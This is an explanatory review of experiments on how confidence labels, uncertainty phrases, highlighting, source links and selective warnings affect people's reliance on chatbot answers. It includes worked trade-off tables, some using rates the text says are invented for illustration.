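A chatbot could help readers more by indicating how likely each answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' internal probabilities with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. It used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

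The error was much larger for people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models therefore had information about their own uncertainty that their usual explanations did not convey.

Putting that uncertainty into words can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the range is wide enough to show that such phrases could discourage people from relying on a model's doubtful answers, though careless use of the confident ones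 could lead people to rely on wrong answers.

Highlighting has a similar weakness if it marks uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. Bo and colleagues highlighted a word in red if the model gave it a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was below about 61%. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it can also occur because several words would fit equally well, such as "start" and "begin".

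Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested whether people believe a confidence label even when it is misleading. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. For example, one gave the starting dose of the drug as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most screenshots included a confidence label, such as "high confidence" or "30%". Right and wrong answers each appeared with both high and low confidence labels.

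Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The indicator and the answer's correctness therefore had similarly small effects on ratings, and the indicator's effect did not depend significantly on whether the indicator was accurate. Participants could not look anything up, so the experiment measures first impressions, not what people would do with an answer.

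Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users and found that they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought "high confidence" meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Sources and explanations

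Sources give people a way to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 Americans and a fictional AI system called Theta. They used 12 two-choice questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight of Theta's answers, four of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

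| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people intuitively get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of that reduction. This matters for retrieval grounding because grounded chatbots usually give both links and explanations.

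Explanations may still help when a chatbot is usually right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people with links alone got 52.6% of the questions right, slightly more than the 51.5% for people with links and explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have scored 69.2% with links alone and 74.2% with both. But someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90% without rejecting any wrong ones, so researchers need to report reliance on wrong answers separately.

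Links helped most when people opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right only 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't open any. The difference may partly reflect the kind of person who opens links.

People also opened links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones (28.2% and 27.9% when there was no explanation), so they evidently could not tell which answers needed checking. They did sometimes notice when an explanation contradicted itself. Theta's explanation for one wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent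 and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, so differences between the questions could explain some of the gap.

Without an explanation or links to help them resolve their doubts, participants often agreed with wrong answers. They said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, yet they agreed with 78.2% of these answers.

### When people don't open the links

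People can also be swayed by links they never open. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to wrong answers raised people's confidence in their final choice from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most of those choices were wrong. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible because it had sources.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 American adults rate Google's AI-written answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust did not change significantly.

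The researchers conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because they changed only one link per answer and the effect of links was small to begin with. An answer whose links were all broken might have lost more trust. The experiment shows that people rarely notice a single bad link. On average, pages with links got only about a third of a click more than pages without them, so most people probably didn't open any. During the first three searches, people who had links spent more time on each page than the other groups, but the difference then shrank.

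Li and Aral measured trust, while Kim and colleagues measured reliance, which helps explain why links look better in one experiment than in the other. The content of the links also matters. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the linked pages often contradicted Theta's wrong answers, so anyone who opened them had a chance to find the error, but a broken link would not have helped.

People's own reports suggest much more checking than these experiments found. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they checked chatbot answers some but not all of the time, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The survey covered all kinds of checking, and people may take more care with their own questions than with a researcher's. But people who check only some of the time could still miss most errors.

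A chatbot's style can further reduce the urge to check. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Options for verifying the information helped make people more sceptical, but only about half of people used them, according to a Russian newspaper's account of what is evidently the same experiment, with 477 adults (Век, 2026, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*).

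### What happens as errors become rarer

Retrieval grounding supplies links that make answers easier to check, but it also reduces errors, so each check is less likely to find one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about one minute longer on a question when they opened a source. At that rate, a person who checks every answer spends about ten extra minutes for each wrong answer they come across if one in ten is wrong, and about 100 minutes if grounding reduces the error rate to one in a hundred. Many people would reasonably stop checking, and they would then accept a larger share of the remaining errors.

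Less checking by readers does not usually cancel the benefit of grounding. Suppose readers accept 80% of wrong answers before grounding. If they stop checking altogether afterwards, they will accept every wrong answer that remains. Grounding that removes more than a fifth of the errors will still reduce the number of wrong answers they accept. On the HalluHard test, web search cut GPT-5.2's average error rate by 29%, which is above that threshold. On the legal questions, search did not lower the model's error rate at all, so any drop in checking would leave readers worse off.

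The errors that remain after search may also be harder to catch. Search prevents invented references better than it prevents misreadings of real documents. A reader can expose an invented reference with one click, but finding a misreading takes more work. Opening the link won't expose an error in the document itself, such as an outdated minimum wage of £12.21. The links that helped people in Kim and colleagues' experiment therefore probably wouldn't help when an answer is wrong because its source is wrong.

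### Warning about every answer or only the doubtful ones

Unlike a constant label, a selective warning can help a reader decide which answers to check, if the software behind it is good enough. Suppose that, in the 100-answer example, software puts a warning on 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, and readers accept 40% of the answers with a warning. (These rates are invented, to show how the trade-off works.)

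| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 72 | 8 |
| Label on every answer | 63 | 7 |
| Selective warning, with 80% of the other answers accepted | 68.4 | 5.6 |
| Selective warning, with 95% of the other answers accepted | 80.6 | 6.2 |

In the third row, the selective warning prevents 2.4 wrong acceptances and loses 3.6 right ones. That is 1.5 right acceptances lost for each wrong one prevented, compared with nine for the constant label. A more sensitive warning would prevent more errors but lose more right acceptances for each error prevented. If it covered 9 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, it would prevent 3.6 wrong acceptances and lose 18 right ones, a ratio of five to one. Readers would also see it on more than half of all answers, so alarm fatigue could set in again.

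The last row of the table covers readers who take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. On average, they accept 3.8 of the four wrong answers that the software missed, instead of 3.2. But they also accept many more right answers, and they still accept fewer wrong ones overall than they would with no warnings. Their extra trust is mostly justified, because 81 of the 85 answers without a warning are right.

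At the same acceptance rates, a system that catches fewer than about 27% of wrong answers leads readers to accept more wrong answers than they would without warnings. In tests by Yu and colleagues, two trained classifiers caught less than that share on one set of answers.

None of these experiments measured which answers people accepted when a warning system sometimes missed errors. The closest evidence is from Warren and colleagues, who showed participants some wrong answers marked as high confidence. Participants rated answers with that mark as slightly more accurate, whether or not the answers were right. The experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues on labelled images also found a small rise in belief in the unlabelled ones. Both effects were much smaller than the rise from 80% to 95% in the table, so false reassurance may be a minor problem. But an experiment with a single screenshot can't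 measure how people respond after they have seen the warnings work for months.

Discovering a missed error can reduce trust in a chatbot. When Warren and colleagues revealed which answers had been wrong, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and it fell further if the wrong answer had been marked as high confidence. One interviewee said he would "probably not use AI again" after such a mistake. The researchers suggest that confidence indicators should therefore err on the side of caution. Outside an experiment, though, many users never learn that an answer was wrong, so their trust would not fall.

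Selective highlighting can also lower trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral marked well-supported statements in green and contested ones in orange on some pages, and only the contested ones on others. Averaged over both kinds of page, trust was 0.16 points lower than for the same answers without highlighting. Trust was 0.34 points lower on pages with only orange marks than on pages with both colours. People also spent about five seconds less on each page with highlighting. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results do not show whether they distrusted the orange statements in particular.

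Readers also need to know what the software has checked. A checker that compares answers only with the retrieved documents would put a warning on an invented wage of £14.00 but not on the outdated £12.21. A reader who takes a missing warning to mean that the answer is true would therefore accept £12.21.
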